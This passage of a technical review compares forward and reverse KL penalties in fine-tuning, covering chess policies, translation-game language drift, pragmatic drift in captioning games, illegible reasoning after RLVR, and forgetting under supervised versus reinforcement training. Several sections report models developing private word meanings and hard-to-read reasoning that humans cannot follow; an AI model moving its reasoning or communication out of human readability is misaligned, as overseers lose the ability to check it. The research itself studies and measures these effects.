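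Without a penalty, the policy collapsed onto a single line of opening moves. It improved at short forced checkmates but became far worse at long ones. For checkmates in five moves, its probability of playing the whole solution fell to 7% of the original network's. Only forward KL raised the probability of playing the whole solution for checkmates of every length. The reverse-KL policy concentrated its moves about twice as heavily and lost the hardest solutions.

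The two policies were nevertheless statistically tied in playing strength. A player needs only one good move in each position, so the extra variety brought no measurable advantage in games. Similarly, the forward-KL and reverse-KL policies gave correct single answers on Bird about equally often.

Miłosz and colleagues also found that in most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had already ranked the winning move second or third. Training with forward KL recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. They conclude that forward KL preserves the promising moves the network already considers but does not drive the discovery of new ones, whereas Deng and colleagues hope it will drive discovery in mathematics.

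The chess experiment is the clearest evidence that the direction of the KL divergence itself affects variety, but a chess position offers a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step. The chess network had also learned from records of a search that tried many moves, so its original distribution was unusually worth preserving.

### From solutions to language

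The evidence for forward KL is strongest where a policy must keep abilities that the new training doesn't exercise, as on Spider, and where the initial model's alternatives are good, as in chess. Forward KL gave no advantage in pass@16 on the SQL task the policy trained on, and results in competition mathematics conflict. Where the initial model needs correcting more than preserving, a penalty that restores its old behavior may well be a hindrance.

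Pass@k is a poor measure of how varied a policy's language is. On Spider, a program runs the query and compares the result with the correct one, so a policy that introduced every query with the same sentence would score as well as one that explained each query in different words. A policy may also use only one method but describe it in many ways. The SQL style test comes closer to measuring variety in language, but its five styles were artificial, and Li and colleagues recognised them by their opening words.

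Evidence on ordinary text is more limited. With f-DPO, forward KL produced more varied wording than reverse KL, and with MARA it produced more distinct answers, but chance or differences in penalty strength could explain both results.

None of these measures compares the policy's variety with that of people. A higher score is not always better, as the garbled film reply shows. For someone who wants to preserve human language, a more useful test would check whether the policy still uses expressions, including rare ones, about as often as people do in similar situations. A policy that has lost "I enjoyed it" would fail this test even if it had replaced the phrase with ten new ones.

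## Evidence on meaning

Suppose a model that names the animals in pictures has swapped the words "cat" and "dog". If cats and dogs are equally common, the model still uses each word half the time, so a KL divergence computed on its words alone is zero in both directions. The result changes when the calculation includes the picture. If the reference names the animal correctly 99% of the time and the model names it wrongly 99% of the time, the divergence for each picture is

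0.99 · log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.99) = 4.5 nats

The KL divergence here is the same in both directions. As with the swapped colour words earlier, an anchor in either direction therefore penalises the swap only if it takes the picture into account.

If 60% of the pictures show cats, the swap also changes how often the model says each word, but the divergence computed without the picture is still only 0.08 nats. The divergence between two overall word distributions cannot exceed the average divergence given the input, because averaging over inputs can cancel differences but not create them.

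### The translation game

To measure such changes, Lee, Cho and Kiela designed the French-to-English-to-German translation game described earlier (*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, 2019). Both models first learned from translated TED talks, then trained together on captions of 30,000 images. The reward for an English message was the log-probability that the English-to-German model gave to the correct German caption. The captions also exist in English, so one can compare each message with a human-written caption.

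Lee and colleagues tried adding two rewards. One was the message's log-probability under a language model trained on English text. The other, which they call grounding, came from a model that matches captions to images and was higher when the message fitted the right image. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for the jointly trained models.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
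| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| French-to-English model frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language model trained on Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With a language model trained on image captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With the Wikipedia language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With the caption language model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

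With only the task reward, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost 15. One model began to write "punk" for "child" and did so in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child", although no training text linked the two words. In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the German model still produced "Kind", German for "child", so the new meaning did not lower the reward.

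The language-model reward restored grammar much better than meaning. Lee and colleagues measured how often a word in the human translation also appeared in the model's message. With the language-model reward, the share rose from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. In one example, the reward turned a message ending in "table table table" into a nearly grammatical sentence about an old man in a jacket, but left out that the jacket was black. When the grounding reward was added, the message mentioned the black jacket again. Lee and colleagues still saw some replacements like "punk" with the language-model reward alone, but none with both rewards.

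The average gain from grounding is less certain than these examples suggest. With the Wikipedia language model, grounding raised English BLEU by an average of 2.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 1.3 to 1.9. Lee and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but their test compares sentences from one run of each kind, so it doesn't account for variation across runs. Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia text made a larger difference, 3.4 points.

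### Why likely English lost its meaning

Lu and colleagues point out in their paper on seeded iterated learning that the language-model reward is a reverse-KL penalty without its entropy term. It therefore does not reward the policy for varying its outputs, and neither does the simplest variant that Jaques and colleagues tried with melodies.

The vocabulary counts fit this account. On the TED talk test sentences, the human translations used 5,303 different tokens and the model before joint training used 4,657. The model's count fell to 3,819 with the language-model reward, and it overused tokens that are common in the language model's training text, such as quotation marks. The count rose to 4,933 with only the task reward. The fit isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues also gave the policy an entropy bonus in every run, with a weight tuned independently of the language-model reward. This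 bonus may have replaced some of the missing entropy term.

The missing entropy can explain a narrow vocabulary but not the lost black jacket. A simpler explanation for that loss is that the English language model is not given the French sentence, so it scores a message only as English, regardless of what the message was supposed to convey.

Bayes' rule shows why grounding helps. For any message and image,

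log p(message) + log p(image | message) = log p(message | image) + log p(image)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so adding the two rewards with equal weight has the same effect as rewarding messages that are likely given the image. Because Lee and colleagues trained the two scoring models separately and tuned their weights, the equation only approximates their reward.

Lu and colleagues tried the full reverse-KL penalty in the translation game, again with an English language model that didn't take the French as input. The policy did worse than with no anchor, in both English and German. Without the entropy term, the penalty gave better results than no anchor. They think the entropy term encouraged too much exploration.

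The cat and dog example suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the reference gives each word a probability of one half, whatever the picture shows. A speaker who names the animal correctly 99% of the time then has a reverse KL of 0.64 nats per picture. A speaker who swaps the two words has the same KL, and one who ignores the picture as the reference does has zero. A reverse-KL penalty from a reference without the input therefore discourages the policy from using the input. The usual reverse-KL penalty doesn't have this problem because its reference is a frozen copy of the policy that receives the same input. The failure of this baseline is therefore not evidence against the usual penalty.

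When both distributions include the input, the direction of KL can still matter for words like "punk". Suppose that, for a picture of a child, the reference assigns a probability of 99% to "child" and 0.01% to "punk". A policy that switches to "punk" in 43% of cases, the share that Lee and colleagues observed, has a forward KL of about 0.56 nats and a reverse KL of about 3.3 nats. Reverse KL is high for a word that people would almost never use there, for the same reason that it is high for invented strings. If two plausible words swap probabilities, the forward and reverse KL are equal.

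### Supervised self-play against seeded iterated learning

In supervised self-play, the human data are French sentences with their English translations, so the supervised anchor includes the input. Lu and colleagues compared it with their own method, seeded iterated learning, which uses no human text after pretraining. A cycle of their method goes as follows:

1. A copy of the French-to-English model, the teacher, trains with its German partner on the task reward for 4,000 steps.
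2. The teacher translates French captions into English.
3. The original model, the student, imitates these translations for 200 steps.
4. The German model practises on the student's English for 300 steps, and the cycle starts again from the student.

The idea of a short imitation phase comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner with little time picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so a short phase should pass on ordinary English and filter out the teacher's new private usages. After most imitation phases, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

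The third column of the table gives the negative log-likelihood of the messages under that language model, so lower values mean the English is more ordinary. The last column measures meaning by how often a second program, given the message, picks the right image out of twenty. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Each row averages five runs, at the point in training where the German was best.

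| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Right image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
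| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

With α at 1, the supervised anchor preserved both the form and the meaning of the English without making the German worse. Seeded iterated learning made the English more ordinary than it was before joint training, but the English conveyed the image no better. The method had an advantage of about one point in German.

People's judgements broadly agree with the automatic scores. Lu and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of English translations. When people could see the French source, they preferred supervised self-play and seeded iterated learning to the model before joint training, each 60% of the time. When the French was hidden, they preferred the original model to supervised self-play 69% of the time and to seeded iterated learning 59% of the time. Training had apparently made the translations slightly more accurate but slightly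 less natural. The 60% results could easily be due to chance, because there were only about thirty comparisons for each pair of methods.

The best point in a run is a poor guide to what happens later. In their follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues trained for up to 200,000 steps, and supervised self-play couldn't maintain its English scores beyond about 150,000 steps. This late collapse coincided with opposed gradients. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its fine-tuned model gave human translations a much lower probability than supervised self-play did.

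That last measure is a cross-entropy on human text, so it equals forward KL plus a constant. The likelihood of the model's own messages under a language model is closer to what a reverse-KL penalty measures. Seeded iterated learning did well on the likelihood of its own messages but badly on that of human translations. It wrote ordinary English but gave too little probability to some of the English that people write. Supervised seeded iterated learning, which adds the human pairs to the teacher's training, ended with the highest English BLEU and recovered part of the lost likelihood of human translations. Mixing human pairs into the text that the student imitates was much less reliable.

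An anchor also has to stay in place throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with the task reward, the English deteriorated rapidly each time while the German kept improving.

In a smaller game by the same researchers, objects have five properties, and the language has exactly one word for each value of each property. In one run, the speaker began with the right word for a certain value, then gave another word more and more probability until it replaced the right one. A supervised anchor can also weaken with too little data. With only ten labelled objects, the language score under supervised self-play became unstable towards the end, perhaps because the speaker had memorised them.

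How closely the student copies the teacher also matters. Longer imitation did no harm when the student imitated only the teacher's most likely messages, but it lowered the language score when the student minimised forward KL from the teacher's full distribution. Forward KL preserves whatever the reference contains, including any drift.

### Private agreements in ordinary English

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared a KL penalty with a supervised term and had people judge the result. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick that scene. The speaker starts as a captioning model trained on human captions. The table covers pairs of similar scenes, where a random guess is right half the time. The last column gives the average log-probability of a message under a captioning model that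 sees the target scene.

| Speaker | Success with its trained partner | Success with people | Log-probability given the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −7.7 |
| Reward only | 82% | 62% | −279.6 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −10.8 |
| Reward with a supervised term, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −19.7 |
| Reward with a supervised term, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.6 |
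| Reward used only to choose among captions | 83% | 86% | −8.6 |

Human listeners' success rates showed no clear difference between the two anchors, given that each rate comes from 400 judgements and has a standard error of about two percentage points. Both anchors kept the messages close to ordinary captions, but people were still less successful with these messages than with those from the captioning model trained without a reward.

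The anchors differed more in the trained partner's accuracy, which was 21 to 23 points higher than people's with the supervised term and 10 points higher with the KL penalty. Lazaridou and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of what they call pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and its partner agree on an interpretation that a human listener doesn't share. By that measure the KL penalty did better, but the speaker trained with it also learned less of the task. The paper doesn't specify the order of the distributions in its KL term, so the comparison can't show whether forward or reverse KL is better.

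Pragmatic drift can happen even when every sentence is correct. In another experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. When training adjusted only the speaker's choice of caption, people picked the right scene 92% of the time and the trained partner 88%. When training also adjusted how both models processed the images, the partner rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The partner still picked the right one, possibly because the two models used the sentence to indicate something else, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

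An anchor might not prevent this agreement, as a simple example shows. Suppose two captions fit both scenes, and people use each half the time. A speaker follows a private rule 99% of the time, using one caption if the target is the brighter scene and the other if it is darker. In this game a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the rule raises the average reward from 0 to 0.98. The speaker's reverse KL from human usage is 0.64 nats and its forward KL is 1.61. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalties are 0.06 and 0.16, both much smaller than the gain in reward.

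Keeping the listener from adapting is a more direct defence. Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the partner with a fixed listener trained on descriptive human captions. People then understood the speaker with the KL penalty 75% of the time, up from 69%. The speaker with the supervised term, at a weight of 0.1, did not improve, scoring 68%.

The method with the highest success with people left the captioning model unchanged and used the reward only to choose among 20 of its captions. A caption must be among the 20 samples to be chosen, so this method can make it at most 20 times as likely as before, and the reverse KL from the captioning model's distribution can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats. Meanings still shifted sometimes. One speaker that used this method said "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground. The captioning model occasionally makes false statements, and choosing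 by reward can favor them if the partner finds them useful.

### Drift defined as forward KL

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly favour readable reasoning. Here the same model is both speaker and listener, because it reads its own reasoning to produce the answer, so it could develop private meanings without a partner.

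They define the language drift of a model as the forward KL from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. Human language here means an unknown but fixed distribution over reasoning and answers. They assume that this distribution gives every possible text some probability and that texts have a maximum length. They then prove three theorems:

- Training that never lowers the expected reward can lead to unlimited drift.
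- Supervised training that never raises its loss can't exceed some finite amount of drift.
- Whatever limit one sets on drift, a higher limit allows a higher reward.

In the proof of unlimited drift, the model gradually shifts probability towards the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. The reward rises throughout, while the probability of every other kind of reasoning falls towards zero, so the forward KL grows without limit.

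The proof for supervised training works because the model's probability for a text can't fall to zero without raising the loss. But the lower bound this puts on the probability can be extremely loose. Suppose training starts with a loss of 2 nats, and a text makes up one thousandth of the data. The loss alone guarantees only that the model's probability for that text stays above e^−2000. The theorem also assumes that the training distribution gives every text some probability. A real dataset is finite, so training on it could reduce the probability of a text it doesn't contain to zero without raising the loss.

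The contrast between unlimited and limited drift depends on which direction of KL is used to define drift. Under the same assumptions, the reverse KL of any model from human language can't exceed the negative log-probability of the least likely human text. This bound may be huge, but it is finite, so under a reverse-KL definition drift would be limited even with training on reward alone. Supervised training minimises forward KL from its data, so a forward-KL definition gives it an advantage. The forward-KL definition also counts lost variety as drift. A model that always wrote the same clear human solution to a problem would have infinite drift, even though people could easily read it.

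The theorem about reward and drift has a similar weakness. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a policy keeps human reasoning but shifts probability towards the correct solutions. Its forward KL is 1.2 nats if it is right 99% of the time and 4.9 nats if it errs once in a million. If it never errs, its forward KL is infinite, because people sometimes err, but its reverse KL is only 0.51 nats. If drift were defined by reverse KL, a limit of 0.51 nats would not reduce the reward on this question.

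Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem may be entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model keeps writing the reasoning that leads people to wrong answers but then answers correctly, the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. This is a good argument about that kind of model, but a model can also improve by writing correct human reasoning more often, as in the example.

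The theorem concerns the best reward any policy could reach, which training may not find. In the translation game, the runs with a language-model reward stayed closer to English and produced better German than the run without it.

None of the theorems covers reinforcement learning with an anchor. A reverse-KL penalty changes the first result considerably. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy under that penalty gives every output at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so its forward KL from the reference is at most 1/β nats, or 10 nats when β is 0.1.

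### A test of readable reasoning

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. Each model learned either from those solutions or by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a recipe that drops the KL penalty. They trained five versions of each with different random seeds.

To test how readable the reasoning was, three other small models read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed which answer the writer would give. Each solution was cut off at ten points, from the very beginning to nine tenths of the way through. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, whether or not that answer was right. In the table, a negative difference means that reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned from written solutions. For the last column, the readers were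 models of the same type, trained the same way but with different seeds.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement | Accuracy after supervised training | Difference in legibility | Difference at similar accuracy | Difference with readers of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

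Reinforcement learning made the output of Llama and Gemma harder to follow, but not that of Qwen. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the task was new to Llama and Gemma, which had solved almost no problems beforehand, so they had to discover new behaviour and developed new language in the process. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on Qwen alone, which differs from the other two models in several ways, including size and accuracy.

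Versions of Llama and Gemma trained with reinforcement learning also had more trouble following each other than versions trained on written solutions did. If each training run produces its own usage, a second model trained the same way may not read the first model's output reliably.

Some of the printed examples show a shift in meaning. For a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100, the Llama version trained with reinforcement learning wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100". Others are perfectly readable, but they restate each fact before calculating anything, which delays the answer and so lowers their score on this test. No human readers took part.

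The experiment compares training on human solutions with training without an anchor. No run combined reinforcement with a supervised term or a reverse-KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether either addition would have kept the reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller note that they haven't yet tested the theorem about reward and drift, and that their models' language drifted much less than that of some frontier models.

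### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Reports about larger models describe stronger effects. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller add that the mixing may not be drift as they define it, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation.

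A 2025 study by Jose found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense to people. Removing those passages made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the passages had a function, as "punk" did for the German model. But the models may have done worse simply because the edited text differed from anything they would have written.

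## Whether direction or the source of samples explains the results

Several experiments have found that supervised training on written answers often makes a model much worse at other tasks, while learning the same task by reinforcement hardly affects them. This is the opposite of what should happen if forward KL protects all of a model's abilities and reverse KL lets some of them be lost, since supervised training should then cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

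The usual account of the two directions may be wrong for large models, or direction may matter less than the source of the training text. In supervised training, the text usually comes from people or a stronger model, while in reinforcement learning it comes from the policy itself. Which explanation is right affects the choice of anchor, because a supervised anchor also trains the policy on text it did not write.

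### How much each method forgets

*Retaining by Doing* compares supervised training with reinforcement learning. Researchers at Princeton trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving arithmetic puzzles. The supervised models learned from answers by Llama 3.3 70B that a checker had marked correct. The reinforcement-learning models learned from rewards based on the same kind of checker. The researchers then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests.

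The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Lost" is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, so a negative number is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt.

| New task | Supervised, gained | Lost | REINFORCE, gained | Lost | GRPO, gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
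| Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern: it lost 5.6 to 29.2 points after supervised training and at most 0.2 after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the models did not learn the new task as well, even with more passes through the data.

Supervised training on arithmetic puzzles also made Llama worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, its replies beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies. The share fell to 0% after supervised training, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

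The reverse-KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. GRPO produced a similar balance between learning and forgetting with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. The size of the losses under REINFORCE also suggests that GRPO's way of scoring answers is not the main cause.

### One peak and two peaks

To find out how reverse KL could preserve more than forward KL, the Princeton researchers ran a simulation with bell curves. The target has an old peak at −3, which represents existing knowledge, and a new peak at 3.5. The old peak holds 75% of the probability and the new one holds 25%. They measured the policy's overlap with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training once its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

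A policy with a single peak started on the old peak and had to leave it to reach the new one. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. This agrees with the usual account that reverse KL forgets more, though the difference is small.

The researchers think a policy with two peaks is closer to a real language model. Their policy had one peak near the old target peak and a second at 0.5, between the two target peaks. Under reverse KL, the second peak moved to the new target peak and the first stayed almost intact. Under forward KL, the second peak stretched towards the new data before probability moved from the first peak, which lost 0.12 of its overlap.

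The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. The forward-KL policy learned only from samples of the new peak, although three quarters of the target lies in the old one. If forward KL had been computed on the whole target, most of the samples would have come from the old peak. The learning rates also differed. The forward-KL run that lost 0.12 used a rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, the forward-KL policy didn't reach the new peak.

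The reverse-KL policy also began to forget when the researchers placed the new peak 4 to 6 units, rather than 3, from the policy's second peak.

### New answers and old data

Supervised training on a new task and a supervised anchor use the same loss, but on different text. Suppose a policy divides its probability between old behaviour, with share a, and new behaviour, with share 1 − a. Training on examples of the new behaviour alone minimises

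−log(1 − a)

which is lowest when a is zero. Forward KL here protects everything in the new answers, and nothing else. With a supervised anchor on old text, weighted by α, the loss becomes

−log(1 − a) − α · log a

and the best share of old behaviour is α/(1 + α). With α at 3, the policy keeps 75% of its probability on the old behaviour. The direction of KL is the same in both cases, but one pulls the model away from what it used to do and the other pulls it back.

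In a real model, old and new tasks usually have different prompts, so their answers don't compete for the same probability. The model forgets because the same parameters handle both tasks. Training on new answers doesn't directly constrain the model's answers to old prompts, whereas an anchor on old text raises the loss as soon as the model gets worse at that text.

None of the supervised runs in *Retaining by Doing* included old data. Their results are therefore evidence against teaching a new task with answers from another source, but not against using human text as an anchor while the policy learns from a reward. In InstructGPT, adding a likelihood term on pretraining text repaired much of the damage from reinforcement learning, and DPH-RL preserved old skills by training on the initial model's stored answers. Both methods reduced forgetting with a loss that corresponds to forward KL on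 text the current policy had not written.

### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor it found was KL(starting model || trained model), averaged over prompts from the new task. This is forward KL with the starting model as the reference.

The researchers tested many candidates on a small network that classifies images. The network first learned to sort clothes by type and handwritten digits by whether they were even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

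This task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the starting model. Before the further training, the labels for even digits came equally from the five even numbers. A network that still gives each even label 20% of the time is always right and has a forward KL of zero from that distribution. One that answers "0" 96% of the time and each of the other four 1% of the time is also always right, but its forward KL is 2.1 nats. Reinforcement learning leaves the choice of correct label open, while the supervised labels pushed the network towards an arbitrary choice, such as "0" for every even digit.

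A curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on reverse KL explained 93%, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either direction as a predictor. Changes in the network's weights explained less than 60%. In the language-model experiments, which used Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, forward KL explained 71%.

Another experiment tested whether distance from the starting model, rather than the training method, caused the forgetting. It used supervised labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, which keeps that model's proportions among correct labels. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a separate test, supervised training on data generated by a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's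 balance between learning and forgetting. Maximizing the likelihood of supervised examples can therefore preserve old skills very well if the examples stay close to what the model already does.

*RL's Razor* also has a theorem about why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policies that the model can represent meet certain conditions, training converges to the always-successful policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. However, forward KL was the direction that best predicted forgetting.

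The proof assumes that training repeatedly discards wrong answers, fits the policy nearly exactly to the correct ones, and samples again. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes only a small step before sampling again, so it can end at a different policy. In the earlier example with a common and a rare correct answer, small steps without a penalty raised the ratio between their probabilities from 10 to about 50, while the closest always-correct policy would have kept it at 10. Policies in the experiments do tend to stay close to where they started, but this doesn't guarantee that they keep their original variety.

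### Fresh and stale answers

The runs in *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty, so something else kept the policies close to the starting model. Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, *RL's Razor* compared four methods on the science questions.

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
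|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | Supervised training | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row gave similar results, with little forgetting, and the two in the bottom row caused more. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of wrong answers. This is one of the cleanest comparisons in research on forgetting, but it covers only one task and one small model.

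To limit forgetting, the answers also have to be recent. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained with supervised learning on the initial model's own correct answers, up to five per prompt, still forgot a great deal. Models trained on new answers generated at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing, and their accuracy on the new task was about the same as with ordinary supervised training or higher. Supervised training on the answers that a GRPO run produced during training led to only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

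The poor result with the initial model's own answers is surprising given *RL's Razor*, because that model's correct answers are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to it. But a few samples per prompt approximate that distribution poorly, because the likelihood loss raises their probability relative to other answers, as it did with DPH-RL's stored answers. The measured distances fit this explanation. For Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions, forward KL from the initial model was 52.4 after training on its own stored answers, 61.1 after training on the larger model's answers, and 2.6 after GRPO.

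The same measurements weaken the claim that forward KL determines forgetting. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, its correlation with the loss of old skills was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. Training Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic with GRPO produced a forward KL of 70.6 from the initial model, with no loss of old skills. Supervised training on instructions produced a smaller KL, 61.1, but lowered the model's scores on other tasks by 26.2 points. The same KL may not mean the same amount of change on different tasks, but a developer still could not rely on one threshold for all of them.

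These experiments can't fully separate the effect of the sample source from the effect of the KL direction. Training on the policy's own correct answers uses a likelihood loss, as supervised training does. But when those answers are freshly sampled from the current policy, the average step is the same as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* showed that switching from fixed to fresh samples also changes the KL direction the loss follows.

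### A reverse-KL penalty on supervised training

One can instead keep the supervised data and add a reverse-KL penalty. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two three-billion-parameter models that were learning mathematics and programming. The penalty was computed exactly, over the whole vocabulary, at each position in the text. Supervised training generates no text, so the positions presumably came from the written solutions.

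The table shows changes in behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, agreeing with users and following instructions, across 112 combinations of model, task and measure. A result counts as shifted if the change is clearly larger than five percentage points.

| Penalty coefficient β | Average change | Shifted results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary supervised training) | 4.68 points | 32 |
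| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The penalty reduced drift without samples from the policy, so keeping a model close to its starting point doesn't require on-policy training. It also undid some improvements, because it pulls the model back from good changes as well as bad ones. Each setting had only one training run. The drift figures come without task scores for the penalised models, so a strong penalty may have reduced drift partly by stopping the models from learning the task.

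Elcock and colleagues report smaller changes after reinforcement learning, averaging 1.53 points compared with 4.96 after supervised training. These figures come from four models and a different set of measures, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.29 in the table. The penalty coefficient in the reinforcement runs was only 0.005, which again suggests that the smaller changes came mostly from learning from the policy's own answers. The penalty in these runs used the k3 estimator. If the code put it in the loss, as GRPO normally does, the reinforcement runs had a forward-KL penalty at each token and the supervised runs had a reverse one. The method that preserved more would then be the one with the forward penalty, though that penalty was very weak.

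### Separating the two in distillation

Distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher, makes it easier to vary direction and source independently. The teacher can give a probability for every possible next token after any text, so a developer can choose the source of the text and compute the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities in either direction.

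The traditional method uses forward KL on text generated by the teacher or taken from a fixed dataset. The student is therefore trained only to continue good text, although in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM changes both the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the samples. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) describes it as using reverse KL and on-policy reinforcement learning. The student generates an answer, and the teacher's probabilities determine the reward. Generalised knowledge distillation, the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, allows the divergence and the source of samples to be chosen separately. A coefficient λ sets the share of text that the student generates, from none at λ = 0 to all at λ = 1.

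#### Direction on fixed text

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) compares divergences on the same fixed answers from the teacher. Students of the same size started from the same weights and used the same training settings. The table gives the average overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) on five sets of instructions. The last column is the paper's own method, DRKL.

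| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | DRKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million parameters | 16.66 | 19.34 | 20.83 |
| GPT-2, 340 million parameters | 19.55 | 20.51 | 21.51 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 20.91 | 21.07 | 23.11 |

Reverse KL gave better answers on average, but its lead shrank from 2.7 points for the smallest student to 0.2 for the largest. This fits Luong and colleagues' explanation that a small student can't copy the teacher's probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, and that reverse KL lets it concentrate on the likely ones. All the students also answered by random sampling at a temperature of 1, so any surplus probability on unlikely tokens could affect their answers. A lower temperature might have helped the forward-KL students without further training.

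Forward KL preserved more varied wording. Distinct-2 was 0.755 with forward KL and 0.600 with reverse KL, although self-BLEU was almost the same for both. The reverse-KL student was also more confident than its teacher.

Luong and colleagues trace the excess confidence to the gradient of reverse KL. Let q be the student's probability for the token that comes next in the training text. Reverse KL then splits into

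KL between the two models on "this token or another" + (1 − q) · KL among the other tokens

The student can reduce the second part by learning the other tokens' proportions, or simply by raising q, which shrinks the factor 1 − q. In the film example, the reference gives its three replies probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Suppose a student gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. "It was good" already has the right probability, so a forward-KL step doesn't change its score. But a reverse-KL step raises its score by 0.28 times the learning rate, because the other two replies have the wrong probabilities.

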